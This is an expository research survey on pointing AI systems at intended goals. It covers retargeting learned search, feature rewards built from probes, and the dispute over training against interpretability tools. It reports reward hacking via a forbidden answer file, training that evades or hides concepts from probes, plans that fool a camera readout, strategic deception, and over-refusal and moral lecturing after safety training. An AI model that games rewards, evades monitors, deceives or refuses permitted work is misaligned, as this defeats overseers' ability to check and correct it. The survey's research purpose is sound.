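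Another commenter compared advanced AI with the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish's search could in principle serve any goal, but its speed comes from knowledge about winning. Making it maximize its number of pawns at some point in the game would mean discarding its evaluation of positions and its tables of solved endgames. Similarly, a retargeted AI might understand human values but be poor at estimating how its actions affect them in the long run. It could then lose to AIs that had not been retargeted.

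Wentworth replied that the most dangerous systems will be general ones, which can't depend so heavily on one goal. Another reader thought an inefficient AI with the right goal would be good enough if competition was mild. The first commenter expected the gap in ability to be too large for that. This disagreement seems the most important because it concerns whether retargeting is worth doing even when it works.

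Current language-model agents weaken the Stockfish comparison because they take on a new task after reading a sentence. But this doesn't show that they have a single internal target that people could edit. When Mythos 5 attacked despite reading an instruction not to, the instruction was only one of several influences on its behavior.

Shah also prefers methods that work with imperfect tools. For example, in a debate between two AIs, one could point out that the other's activations suggest it is thinking about making a pathogen. That would help even if nobody could locate a search process, whereas retargeting needs much more complete knowledge. But partial success at retargeting would still have some value. If researchers could read a system's target but not change it, they could stop training when they saw the wrong one and restart with different settings.

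### Building the planner by hand

Designers could write the search process themselves instead of looking for one. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns a world model and an estimate of how valuable different situations are, and a planner uses both to choose actions. Steven Byrnes, who commented on Wentworth's essay, suggests finding concepts in the learned world model and setting the value of each by hand to high, low or neutral. The vault's owner might give a high value to the diamond being in the room and a low value to anyone interfering with the camera.

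This makes step 2 of Wentworth's plan much easier, because the designers know where the value enters. Byrnes lists several problems that remain:

- Somebody has to decide which concepts get which values.
- Concepts become unclear in unusual cases. These arise as the AI learns new things, and also because it considers inventive plans that would create them.
- An untrained AI doesn't have the right concepts yet, so people need a safe way to run it until it does.
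- An AI's own intentions may be especially hard to locate. Researchers can find "diamond" by showing the system diamonds, but they have no picture to show it of its own plan to deceive someone.

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) also uses a search that people write, but the system works out what one person, the operator, is trying to achieve, so nobody has to choose the concepts to value. A world model learns only to predict observations. One program uses that model to estimate how the operator would act in different situations, and a second infers the utility function that best explains those actions. The planner then looks for actions whose predicted results score well on that function. Since the utility function takes the model's latent states as input, this resembles Hibbard's proposal with an added method for finding the goal.

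The inference balances two considerations. The operator's goal is probably simple to describe, and she is probably fairly good at pursuing it. Let $\pi$ be her way of acting, and let $p$ be the chance that a randomly chosen way of acting would do at least as well by the utility function $U$. Her measured intelligence relative to $U$ is $g = -\log_2 p$, and the probability that $U$ is her goal satisfies

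$$P(U \mid \pi) \propto 2^{-K(U)} \cdot 2^{\,g}$$

where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$.

This lets the system recognise some of the operator's mistakes. Suppose only one in a million random ways of acting would protect her diamond as well as she does, so $g$ is about 20. One Tuesday she forgets to lock the door. The goal "keep the diamond safe, except on that Tuesday" fits her behaviour better, since perhaps one in four million random ways of acting would achieve it as well as she does, so $g$ is about 22. But if the exception takes 15 more bits to describe, the simple goal is still $2^{13}$, or about 8,000, times more probable, so the system concludes that she forgot.

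The same preference for simple goals can go badly wrong. Chess programs, thermostats and evolution might all look like better agents than a person, with simpler goals, so the system has to identify the operator very reliably. People also may not behave enough like maximisers of anything, in which case pursuing the inferred goal could lead to an extreme outcome that the operator would hate.

The greatest difficulty is finding the operator in the world model. According to the essay, nobody knows, even in principle, how to identify all the programs that a neural-network world model is running. One reader asked why anyone with tools that good would need the calculation at all, since they could watch which preferences became active in the model while it talked to the operator, and point to those. The essay's contributors also became less confident. They decided that the learned shortcuts the planner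 needs for speed might develop goals of their own, and one of them came to expect that advanced AI would get its power from a search it had learned inside a single network, which would bring back the problem of finding and retargeting that search.

### Experiments on redirecting networks

Small networks sometimes contain goals that people can change. In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes towards cheese. They found eleven channels of activations that tracked the cheese's location. Editing those channels could send the mouse to a different place, but this gave only partial control because the network also pursued other goals depending on the maze.

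In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) studied goals that last for many steps. They recorded agents visiting coloured locations in a set order while avoiding walls and other colours. Some agents moved on a simple grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. They trained networks to predict each agent's next action and observation, without telling the networks which locations the agent was trying to reach.

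In the grid world, linear probes could nevertheless read the agent's current subgoal from the network's activations, and became more confident as the agent moved. To test whether the networks could also act on a subgoal, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small controller for each one. Each controller changes the activations $e$ at one layer by

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue$$

where $U$ is a table of numbers that the controller has learned. For example, if $e = (2, 1)$ and $U$ adds half of the first number to the second, the result is $(2, 2)$. The original network stays the same.

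The researchers then switched the controllers on one after another, in orders that neither the networks nor the controllers had been trained on. The networks completed these longer routes with a high success rate. This is better evidence of a usable goal than a probe's accuracy, because the same few controllers worked in new combinations. The simplicity of each controller also makes the evidence more convincing, just as it does for readouts.

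Probes read the subgoal well from the middle of the network to the end, but controllers changed it best in the middle. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the later layers turn a subgoal into individual movements, so editing there might come too late. Someone who wanted to retarget the vault's AI therefore couldn't assume that the layer where their probe was most accurate was the best one to edit.

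Choosing controllers this way requires labels for the subgoals. The researchers also trained another network to discover controllers without labels and decide when to switch between them. Its switches matched the real changes in subgoal almost perfectly, but only if the original network had first learned to predict and then stayed fixed. When both networks trained together, the system usually switched only once, at the start.

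The discovered controllers also helped the system learn new routes, with a single reward for completing a whole route correctly. The original network, choosing one action at a time, would succeed about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost nothing to learn from and failed within a million attempts. Learning to choose among the controllers reached a high success rate because the system was trying out sequences of destinations instead of single steps.

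These networks had learned to imitate agents, so representing an agent's goal and acting on it were closely connected. One of Barnett's defenders made a similar point about GPT-4, for which predicting a helpful answer and giving one are nearly the same. The connection may be much weaker in a system like the SmartVault, where predicting and choosing actions are separate. The experiments also used destinations that the networks could observe, so they did not test a goal like the hidden diamond.

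### What planning does to an imperfect readout

Even if the owner connects the search to a readout of the right concept, the readout will still make some errors, and a search for high scores tends to select them. The size of the effect depends on how the errors vary.

Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error, where value and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The highest of 1,000 random scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about $3.24 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.6$. On average, value and error contribute equally to this score, so the chosen plan's true value is only about 2.3. Choosing from the same plans by true value would give an average of 3.24.

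More generally, if the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, a plan with score $s$ has an average value of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value} \mid \text{score} = s] = \frac{s}{1 + \sigma^2}$$

Halving the errors to $\sigma = 0.5$ raises the winning plan's average value to about 2.9. With normally distributed errors, the winning plan always disappoints the owner, but she still benefits from a wider search and a better readout.

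This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme example. In its standard form, half of all errors lie between −1 and 1, but about one in 300 is above 100. The top score among 1,000 plans is then typically around 460, and nearly all of that is error. The table gives the average true value of the plan that each kind of planner chooses.

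| Plans compared | Ranked by true value | Readout with normal errors | Readout with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 0.000006 |

When a readout's errors are heavy-tailed, using it to choose between two plans does more good than using it to choose among a million, even though it is equally accurate in both cases. A test on a few ordinary plans could therefore make the readout look useful without showing anything about how it would perform in a large search.

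Capping the score does not solve this. Suppose one plan in 500 fools the readout and gets the maximum score, while every honest plan scores slightly less. If the planner compares ten plans, there is a 2 per cent chance that at least one fools the readout. If it compares 1,000, the chance is 86 per cent, and the planner chooses such a plan whenever it finds one. Putting the perfect photograph in front of the vault's camera is one such plan.

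The owner could weaken the optimisation by having the planner choose at random from the best-scoring tenth of the plans. Out of 1,000 plans, about two would get falsely high scores from the readout, and both would be among the top 100, so the chance of choosing one falls to about 2 per cent. But in the favourable case, where the readout's errors are normally distributed, the average value of the chosen plan drops from 2.29 to 1.24.

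This protection works only if plans that fool the readout are rare among those the planner considers. A capable search improves the plans that score well instead of drawing plans at random, so it may produce many variations on a single trick. If 50 of the 1,000 plans fool the readout and all 50 score in the top tenth, choosing at random from that tenth picks one of them half the time.

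## Training a model with its own concepts as the reward

Using a readout to choose among plans doesn't change the model. The SmartVault's owner could instead use the readout as a reward to train the AI to propose plans that keep the diamond in the room. A feature reward is a training reward computed from a readout of a model's activations. It removes the need for someone to judge each plan, but training could raise the score either by improving the AI's plans or by changing its activations until the readout gives bad plans a high score.

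### Rewarding a model for correcting its own claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used feature rewards to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as facts. They work at Goodfire, a company that builds tools for examining and changing the internals of AI models. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, to write long, detailed answers on subjects such as law, medicine and people's lives.

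They needed labels first. Gemma wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out about 5 million checkable claims and looked them up on the web. It judged 65 per cent of them supported and 23 per cent unsupported, and left the rest undecided. Gemini also graded Gemma's attempts to fix the unsupported claims. The researchers then trained four probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce Gemini's judgements. Training with the probes repeated these steps:

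1. Gemma answers a question. One probe marks where the answer makes a claim, and a second estimates the probability that the claim is false. Claims with an estimate of at least 0.7 count as doubtful.
2. Gemma sees the answer again with a doubtful claim pointed out. It decides whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short passage to follow it.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes this passage. Using the copy's activations, a third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections.
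4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring passages more likely.

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the reward favours corrections. If $p$ is the probability of success that the probe assigns, a correction earns $p$ and a retraction earns

$$0.65 \times (p - \lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ rises whenever retractions make up more than 40 per cent of the passages. (The reward also keeps $p$ and $p - \lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.95.) With $p = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a correction earns 0.9 and a retraction 0.52. Passages that the original Gemma judges too vague earn nothing, and unreadable ones earn −0.2.

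The score comes from the frozen copy, so Gemma can't raise it by changing how it represents a bad correction. It has to change the words it writes, although it could still find words that the copy scores too highly.

In the main test, the researchers inserted the passages into each answer as Gemma wrote it, using the probes to help choose from 32 drafts of each passage. Hallucinations fell by 58 per cent. The table shows where the reduction came from, averaged over three runs.

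| | Unsupported claims per answer | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, passages inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Same, after counting the claims that the passages put right | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part of the reduction comes from what Gemma writes after an insertion, because it makes fewer mistakes once its own answer contains a correction. The untrained model benefits too. With the same probes and insertions, its hallucinations fell by about 31 per cent, so the training and the choice among 32 drafts together added about 27 points. The 10 points are the best measure of how much the reward changed what Gemma does without help.

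With nothing inserted, Gemma made 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, so it did not reduce hallucinations by saying less. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. In a single run, ordinary fine-tuning on the data used for the reward probes reduced hallucinations by 39.4 per cent with the insertions, but without them the model made as many mistakes as before.

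The probes caught only 56 per cent of the hallucinations. Gemma corrected 22 per cent of those, retracted 36 per cent and mishandled the rest. Keeping a flagged claim earned no reward, even if the claim was true. Before training, Gemma kept between 29 and 44 per cent of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, and afterwards it kept almost none. This did little damage, because the probes wrongly flagged only about one claim per answer, but it shows how easily training can remove a useful behaviour that the reward leaves out. About 3 per cent of answers also went badly wrong. In one, Gemma was describing the legal case Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States when it wrote that it had never heard of the case. It then kept describing the case and retracting what it had written.

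The reward may not refer to Gemma's own concept of a good correction. The reward probes were small networks, more flexible than linear probes, trained on more than 600,000 passages that Gemini had graded. Gemma's activations did contribute something. When the researchers asked Gemma to grade its own passages from 1 to 10 and used those grades to choose among 256 drafts, the chosen passages were right nearly 15 percentage points less often than those the probes chose. But the probes were still imitating Gemini. They cost $3,818 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,064 for asking Gemini each time. Gemini also graded the final results, so training would reward any consistent mistake in its grading, and testing would miss it. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk. For the vault's owner, a reward like this would refer to what a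 very well-informed observer concludes about the diamond.

### Subtracting a concept from the reward

A readout can also remove something unwanted from an existing reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain this using a standard result about training that rewards good answers but penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the best final model is

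$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers are equally helpful and equally likely at first, but one flatters the user and earns 1 more point of reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, the flattering answer ends up $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the other. If a readout $s$ scores the flattery at 1 and the plain answer at 0, training on $r - s$ makes them equally likely again.

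Bhalla and colleagues describe three other methods with the same aim. Designers can remove the flattering examples from the training data. They can also add a prompt that asks for flattery during training, or add the concept direction for flattery to the activations. Both additions are meant to keep the model from learning to flatter without being asked. To compare the methods, the researchers rewrote the answers to 5 per cent of the training prompts to teach a model traits such as overconfidence and cheerfulness. Every method reduced the traits, but removing examples worked less reliably for traits that run through a whole answer. The test favoured the methods, because the researchers had planted the traits and knew what to look for.

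### What a model expresses and what it relies on

Penalising every sign of a concept would sometimes be a mistake, because a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two kinds of rule. A rule about expression, such as "don't write harmful instructions", limits how much of a concept appears in a model's outputs or activations. A rule about reliance limits how much the concept affects a decision. For example, it would allow a model that screens job applications to represent an applicant's gender, as long as the score it gives doesn't depend on gender.

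Fel and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, write both kinds of rule as a constraint on training:

$$\min_{\theta} R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \omega(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $R$ measures how badly it does the task, $\omega$ measures how far it breaks the rule, and $\varepsilon$ is the violation that the designers will tolerate. In practice they minimise $R + \lambda\omega$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the rule counts. For expression, $\omega$ is a penalty computed from a readout of what the model writes. For reliance, one option is

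$$\omega = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\nabla s(h) \cdot v\right)^2\right]$$

where $s(h)$ is the score on which the model bases its decision, $h$ is the activations and $v$ is the concept direction. The product $\nabla s(h) \cdot v$ is how fast the score changes as the activations move along that direction. Suppose the screening model's score is $3h_1 + 2h_2$, where $h_1$ represents experience and $h_2$ represents gender. Increasing $h_2$ by 1 raises the score by 2, so the penalty is 4. It disappears only when the score stops depending on $h_2$, but $h_2$ can still represent gender. All this assumes that the direction changes gender and nothing else.

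Their clearest test used photographs of birds, which the model had to classify as land birds or water birds. In all 2,066 training images, the land birds appeared on land and the water birds on water, so the model could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. The researchers estimated a background direction from 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. During training, they penalised reliance on that direction and re-estimated it every 100 steps.

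They then measured accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background and reported the worst. With ordinary training, this was 51.6 per cent, mostly because the model misclassified water birds on land. With the reliance penalty, it was between 93 and 97.7 per cent, depending on the version. So a pointer to an internal concept supplied information that the training labels lacked, though people still had to notice the problem and provide the paired images.

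In a second test, a model was learning to recognise collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, but every training patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, which doctors use to treat the condition. An AI agent found the problem itself by examining a sparse feature dictionary and listing the features that looked like irrelevant cues. With ordinary training, the model scored 33.3 per cent on the worst group. Several versions of the penalty, using the agent's list, matched or beat the 56 per cent that the same model reached with balanced training data. However, each group had only 25 test patients, and 56 per cent is still poor for a medical test.

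The results for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, show why the distinction between expression and reliance matters. OLMo 3, an open language model, becomes more sycophantic during a stage of training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The test measures how often it changes its answer to a factual question after being told the answer is wrong. Yet a judge model found sycophancy in fewer than 1 per cent of the training examples, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones. A large model wrote most of the preferred answers, and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answers. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic, so OLMo may be learning the difference between the two models instead of anything visible in a single answer.

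That left almost nothing for a rule about expression to penalise. Subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward, filtering the data and adding a prompt all did about as well as training less. The best reliance penalty kept sycophancy close to its earlier level and preserved nearly all the benchmark gains from this stage. The same penalty worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Several other reliance penalties failed, so a designer can't assume that any reasonable version will work.

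### Whether training changes the readout

With a rule about expression, an important choice is whether training can change the activations that the readout uses. Let $\rho$ be the penalty that the readout assigns to text $y$. In simplified form, the gradient of the average penalty has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \omega = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\, \rho\right]$$

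Training moves against this gradient. The first part makes text with a high penalty less likely, and the second changes the activations so that the same text gets a lower penalty. In the vault example, the first part would make the AI less likely to propose a plan that the readout flags as theft, whereas the second would make the readout less likely to flag the same plan.

Designers can remove the second part by treating the score as a fixed number during each update. The activations may still drift for other reasons. Taking the score from a frozen copy, as Prasad and colleagues did, prevents that too.

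Fel and colleagues compared these options on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. A 9-billion-parameter language model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, which was also in a file it was forbidden to open. Under ordinary training, it opened the file in 15 per cent of attempts at first and in every attempt within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a readout for forbidden actions from the reward, the model soon almost never opened the file, and it solved the problem without it in 96 to 98 per cent of attempts. Discarding the attempts in which it cheated worked in only one run out of three.

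"Solved without it" is a weak standard here, because the target was always the lowest number in the range given in the prompt, a pattern the model could learn. But the effect carried over to chess puzzles, where the forbidden file contained the best move. The original model opened that file in 30 per cent of attempts, compared with 99 per cent after ordinary training on the number task and at most 0.4 per cent after training with the readout. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) also reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which makes this behaviour a good candidate for a feature reward.

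Researchers outside Goodfire have tested the riskier option of letting the gradient flow through the probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained two language models that initially complied with harmful requests, using the probe as the only training signal for safety. With a fixed probe, the penalty fell to zero while the models remained harmful. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially.

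However, the answers were often strange. When asked how to make a bomb, one model said a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers were garbled, and at most 1 per cent were clear refusals. The probe penalised harmful content but did not specify what a good answer would be. The method worked better for honesty. In a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, the share of honest answers rose from 47 per cent to between 63 and 75 per cent, depending on the type of probe. The answers also stayed coherent. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the trained model replied that the dinosaur did exist.

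Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment using a readout from a frozen copy of the model as the reward, with no gradient through the score. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness fell from about 0.70 to 0.01 in both models, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 in their reruns of Libon and colleagues' method. The models trained with the frozen copy also refused more harmless requests (14 to 20 per cent, compared with 2 to 10 per cent). With much longer training, their answers turned into moral lectures or repeated refusals, which the readout scored as harmless. Freezing the copy therefore kept training from altering the readout, but not from exploiting it. These figures come from one run per setting and depend on the assumption that "harmful" is a well-defined target.

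The next table shows how well the original probes worked on the trained models. In both rows, guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

| Original probe for | Before training | After training with gradient through the score | After training without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Harmfulness | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

Blocking the gradient clearly helps. A new linear probe recovered the concept in both cases, even when the old one had failed, scoring 0.97 to 0.98 for reward hacking and 0.84 to 0.86 for harmfulness. Libon and colleagues likewise found that new probes worked nearly as well on their trained models as on the original models.

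This is good news for researchers who have labels. But the vault's owner can label only the thefts she can recognise, so each new probe might again track what she would believe instead of what is true. She may also have no way to notice if the old probe has stopped working.

Training against a deception detector can produce an honest model or one that deceives without triggering the detector. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) found in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that which of these happens depends on the training set-up.

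### How a concept moves, disappears or changes form

A readout can fail after training for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Fel and colleagues found three in their experiments with birds.

When the penalty stayed on the original background direction, the model began to store the background along a different one. Background and bird always went together in the training data, so using the background still helped the model predict the labels. Removing the original direction left errors that the background could explain, so training immediately started to build another. The new direction tends to be one that later layers already use, and it may overlap with information about the bird.

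Penalizing a model's reliance on a concept can remove the concept from the model. One version of the penalty multiplies the concept's influence on the decision by the amount of the concept in the activations. In the job example, this product is $2h_2$. Training can make it zero by teaching the model to ignore $h_2$ or by setting $h_2$ to zero for everyone. The second option leaves the model unable to represent gender. That may be fine for gender, but it would be dangerous for tampering with the vault's camera, because an AI has to represent tampering to avoid it.

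The concept can also take a form that no linear probe detects. Suppose $c$ is 1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird, and $b$ is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. A layer could store $c$ and the product $cb$ instead of $b$ itself:

| Bird $c$ | Background $b$ | Stored numbers $(c, cb)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| −1 | 1 | (−1, −1) |
| 1 | −1 | (1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) |

If all four cases are equally common, both stored numbers average zero on each background, and no straight line separates the first two rows from the last two. But a later layer can multiply the stored numbers to get $c \times cb = b$, since $c^2 = 1$. Something similar happened in a vision model when the researchers removed all linear information about the background from one layer. New linear probes did little better than guessing at that layer, but a non-linear probe was almost perfect, and linear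 probes worked again two layers later.

The usual remedy for a moving concept is to re-estimate its direction during training. In one version of the bird experiment, doing this every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85 to 95 per cent. But frequent updates can also make the third outcome more likely. In a tiny artificial network, a linear probe could still easily find the unwanted concept when updates were 20 or more steps apart, but updates 10 or fewer steps apart pushed the concept into a product like $cb$, and the network went on using it almost as well as before.

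The language models have not shown this so far. In the harmfulness experiments, a non-linear probe scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a new linear one, even after 400 updates. A change of direction also doesn't always spoil a probe. With the frozen copy, the average difference between harmful and safe answers turned by about 50 degrees in one model, yet the original probe still scored 0.84. Designers should therefore test a readout directly instead of inferring whether it still works from how far a direction has moved.

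### The dispute over using interpretability in training

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay from Goodfire, makes the broader case for such training. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again, without seeing what each example teaches. A model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang, for example, learns both the maths and the slang. Goodfire wants tools that show developers both lessons and let them keep only the maths. The method should also avoid "fighting backprop", which means trying to block something the training data strongly reward. For instance, removing the pirate direction from each update fails because the model finds another way to learn the slang.

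Critics object that this method trains on a tool that developers need for safety checks. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Critics argue that developers need at least one check that training has not influenced. If developers train on a model's answers, they can still check its written reasoning, and if that becomes unreliable, they can check its activations. If they train on the activations too and the warning signs disappear, the model may have improved or the signs may only have become harder to detect, and developers have no other check to tell which.

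Developers already use such checks. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues helped audit it using descriptions of its activations, and found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. If training had penalised readouts of that belief, the audit might have missed it even if the model still held it.

Goodfire acknowledges the tension and suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse dictionaries, while a test before release can use slower ones, such as activation oracles. This is sensible, but Goodfire admits that all these tools might depend on the same features of how models represent concepts. Activation oracles also have their own blind spots. Goodfire calls every proposed solution hypothetical until someone has tested it extensively.

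Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that people should study such training before ruling it out. All training optimizes a model against some imperfect measure of what developers want, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to accept measures based on a model's outputs but never ones based on its activations. He thinks whether to accept them depends on facts that nobody has established. Developers might also use internal readouts to specify goals that are hard to specify otherwise, such as behaving well for reasons other than being watched. And interpretability does not yet provide a dependable check that such training could ruin, as Nanda says there is no lie detector he trusts.

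He considers some versions safer than others. Training favours whatever improves the score most easily, so a readout only has to be harder to fool than the intended behaviour is to learn. He worries less when no gradient flows through the probe, and more when developers keep retraining it, because retraining pushes the model towards representations that no probe can detect. If they train against a fixed probe, they can probably fit a new one afterwards. One reader replied that if the concept has only moved to another direction, updating the probe should be no riskier than using it in the first place.

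Later experiments support Nanda's view of the gradient but are less clear about retraining. The tiny network hid the concept from linear probes, but the language models of Libon and colleagues did not. Another critic expected reinforcement learning to be worse than a gradient through the probe, because a model might learn to avoid triggering many probes at once. The results for reward hacking and harmfulness so far suggest the opposite. But Fel and colleagues say it is still unknown whether these results will hold for the largest models and training runs. Most of the results also come from a company that sells this kind of technology.

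Arguably, rewards based on internal concepts can work in principle, because something like them seems to work in people. A person can feel distress because she believes a distant friend is suffering, even without seeing or hearing it. In effect, a variable in her world model triggers the feeling, much as Hibbard cared about dogs he couldn't see. This kind of compassion usually lasts a lifetime. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, since people also avoid upsetting news, which spares them distress without helping the friend.

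The remaining disagreement is over the burden of proof. Critics fear that AI companies will adopt any useful method unless somebody first shows that it hides bad behaviour. Nanda replied that other researchers could easily run such tests, and thought early adoption unlikely because companies would be reluctant to complicate their training systems. Another commenter thought the necessary changes to those systems would take a few days. Interest has grown since then. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, and its leaders spoke with the startup several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their company's AI had caused security breaches.

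## Harm, honesty, intent, correction and human values as targets

For a safe AI, designers would have to point to harder things than a diamond, such as harm, honesty, what a user intends, willingness to accept correction, and human values. Four questions help to compare them:

- Can people label clear cases?
- Does the model represent the concept separately from whatever usually accompanies it?
- Does the concept keep its meaning in unfamiliar situations?
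- Can the AI satisfy it by changing the people it refers to?

An AI that aims at a satisfied customer can either improve the service or lower her standards. This problem hardly arises when the target is a diamond's location, because changing the owner's opinions doesn't move the diamond.

### Harm

People can confidently label many requests as harmful, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. But chat models learn to refuse these requests, so a direction that separates them from harmless ones might represent only that the model is about to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request itself, the activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. After the fixed markers that close the user's turn,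 they resembled those for accepted harmless requests. The models seem to represent first whether a request is harmful and then whether they will refuse it.

Zhao and colleagues then asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. A direction that only produced refusals should push the answer towards "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the models represent harm separately from refusal.

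The distinction is useful because some tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong. On prompts that used persuasion, a filter based on one model's harmfulness signal was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found the same separation in a multilingual model. The model detects harm in middle layers that its languages share, but the change in activations that accompanies a refusal is nearly at right angles to the harm direction. This helps explain how such a model can recognise harm in every language and still refuse more reliably in some languages than in others.

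A model's concept of harm is also narrower than the moral content it represents. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of OLMo 3's activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Swapping more of the moral content changed the model's moral judgements more, but it affected refusals no more than swapping a single harm direction did. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral content. This result comes from one model, and Llama's refusals seemed to depend on a broader range of moral content.

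A harmfulness readout fitted to weapons and fraud might miss a new kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction may vary between categories of risk, and *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a post on LessWrong, likewise reports that the subcategories don't converge on one direction. The post adds that high scores on familiar examples can mislead, because a direction may pick up superficial wording.

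A larger gap is that these experiments study harmful requests, not harmful outcomes. Suppose the SmartVault's AI considers opening a loading door, which would crush a guard whom no camera shows. Nothing in the request sounds harmful, so the owner needs a readout of what would happen to the guard, and none of these experiments tests for one.

If designers define harm broadly, an AI told to reduce it could do so by changing people's attitudes. For example, a loss of privacy may count as harm only because people object to it, so the AI could reduce the harm by wearing down their objections. Designers could avoid this by pointing only to injuries, since a broken leg stays broken even if the injured person stops minding, but this would leave out other harms that people care about.

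### Honesty and deception

Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Suppose the vault's AI reports that the diamond is safe after a thief has taken it. The report is a lie if the AI's own world model places the diamond in the thief's bag, but a mistake if its predictor missed the theft. The AI could also deceive the owner without lying, by truthfully telling her that the camera shows a diamond.

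Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are most concerned with strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a case of it, people have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough such cases to test a detector, for three main reasons:

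- A habit can look like a plan. A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, a habit is the likelier explanation. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.
- The model may be playing a part. One test casts it as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its own posture and voice. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.
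- The prompt may change what the model believes. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get it to say otherwise. Its false answers about its identity may have been sincere.

Labelling deception from a model's written reasoning helps today, since current models usually write down any complicated plan to deceive. But a detector trained on these cases may only recognise the writing, and miss deception that the model doesn't write down. Actions could give better evidence. If the vault's AI reports that the diamond is safe while sending guards after the thief, its actions contradict its report. Smith and colleagues see promise in studying agents for this reason, though realistic settings also allow more innocent explanations.

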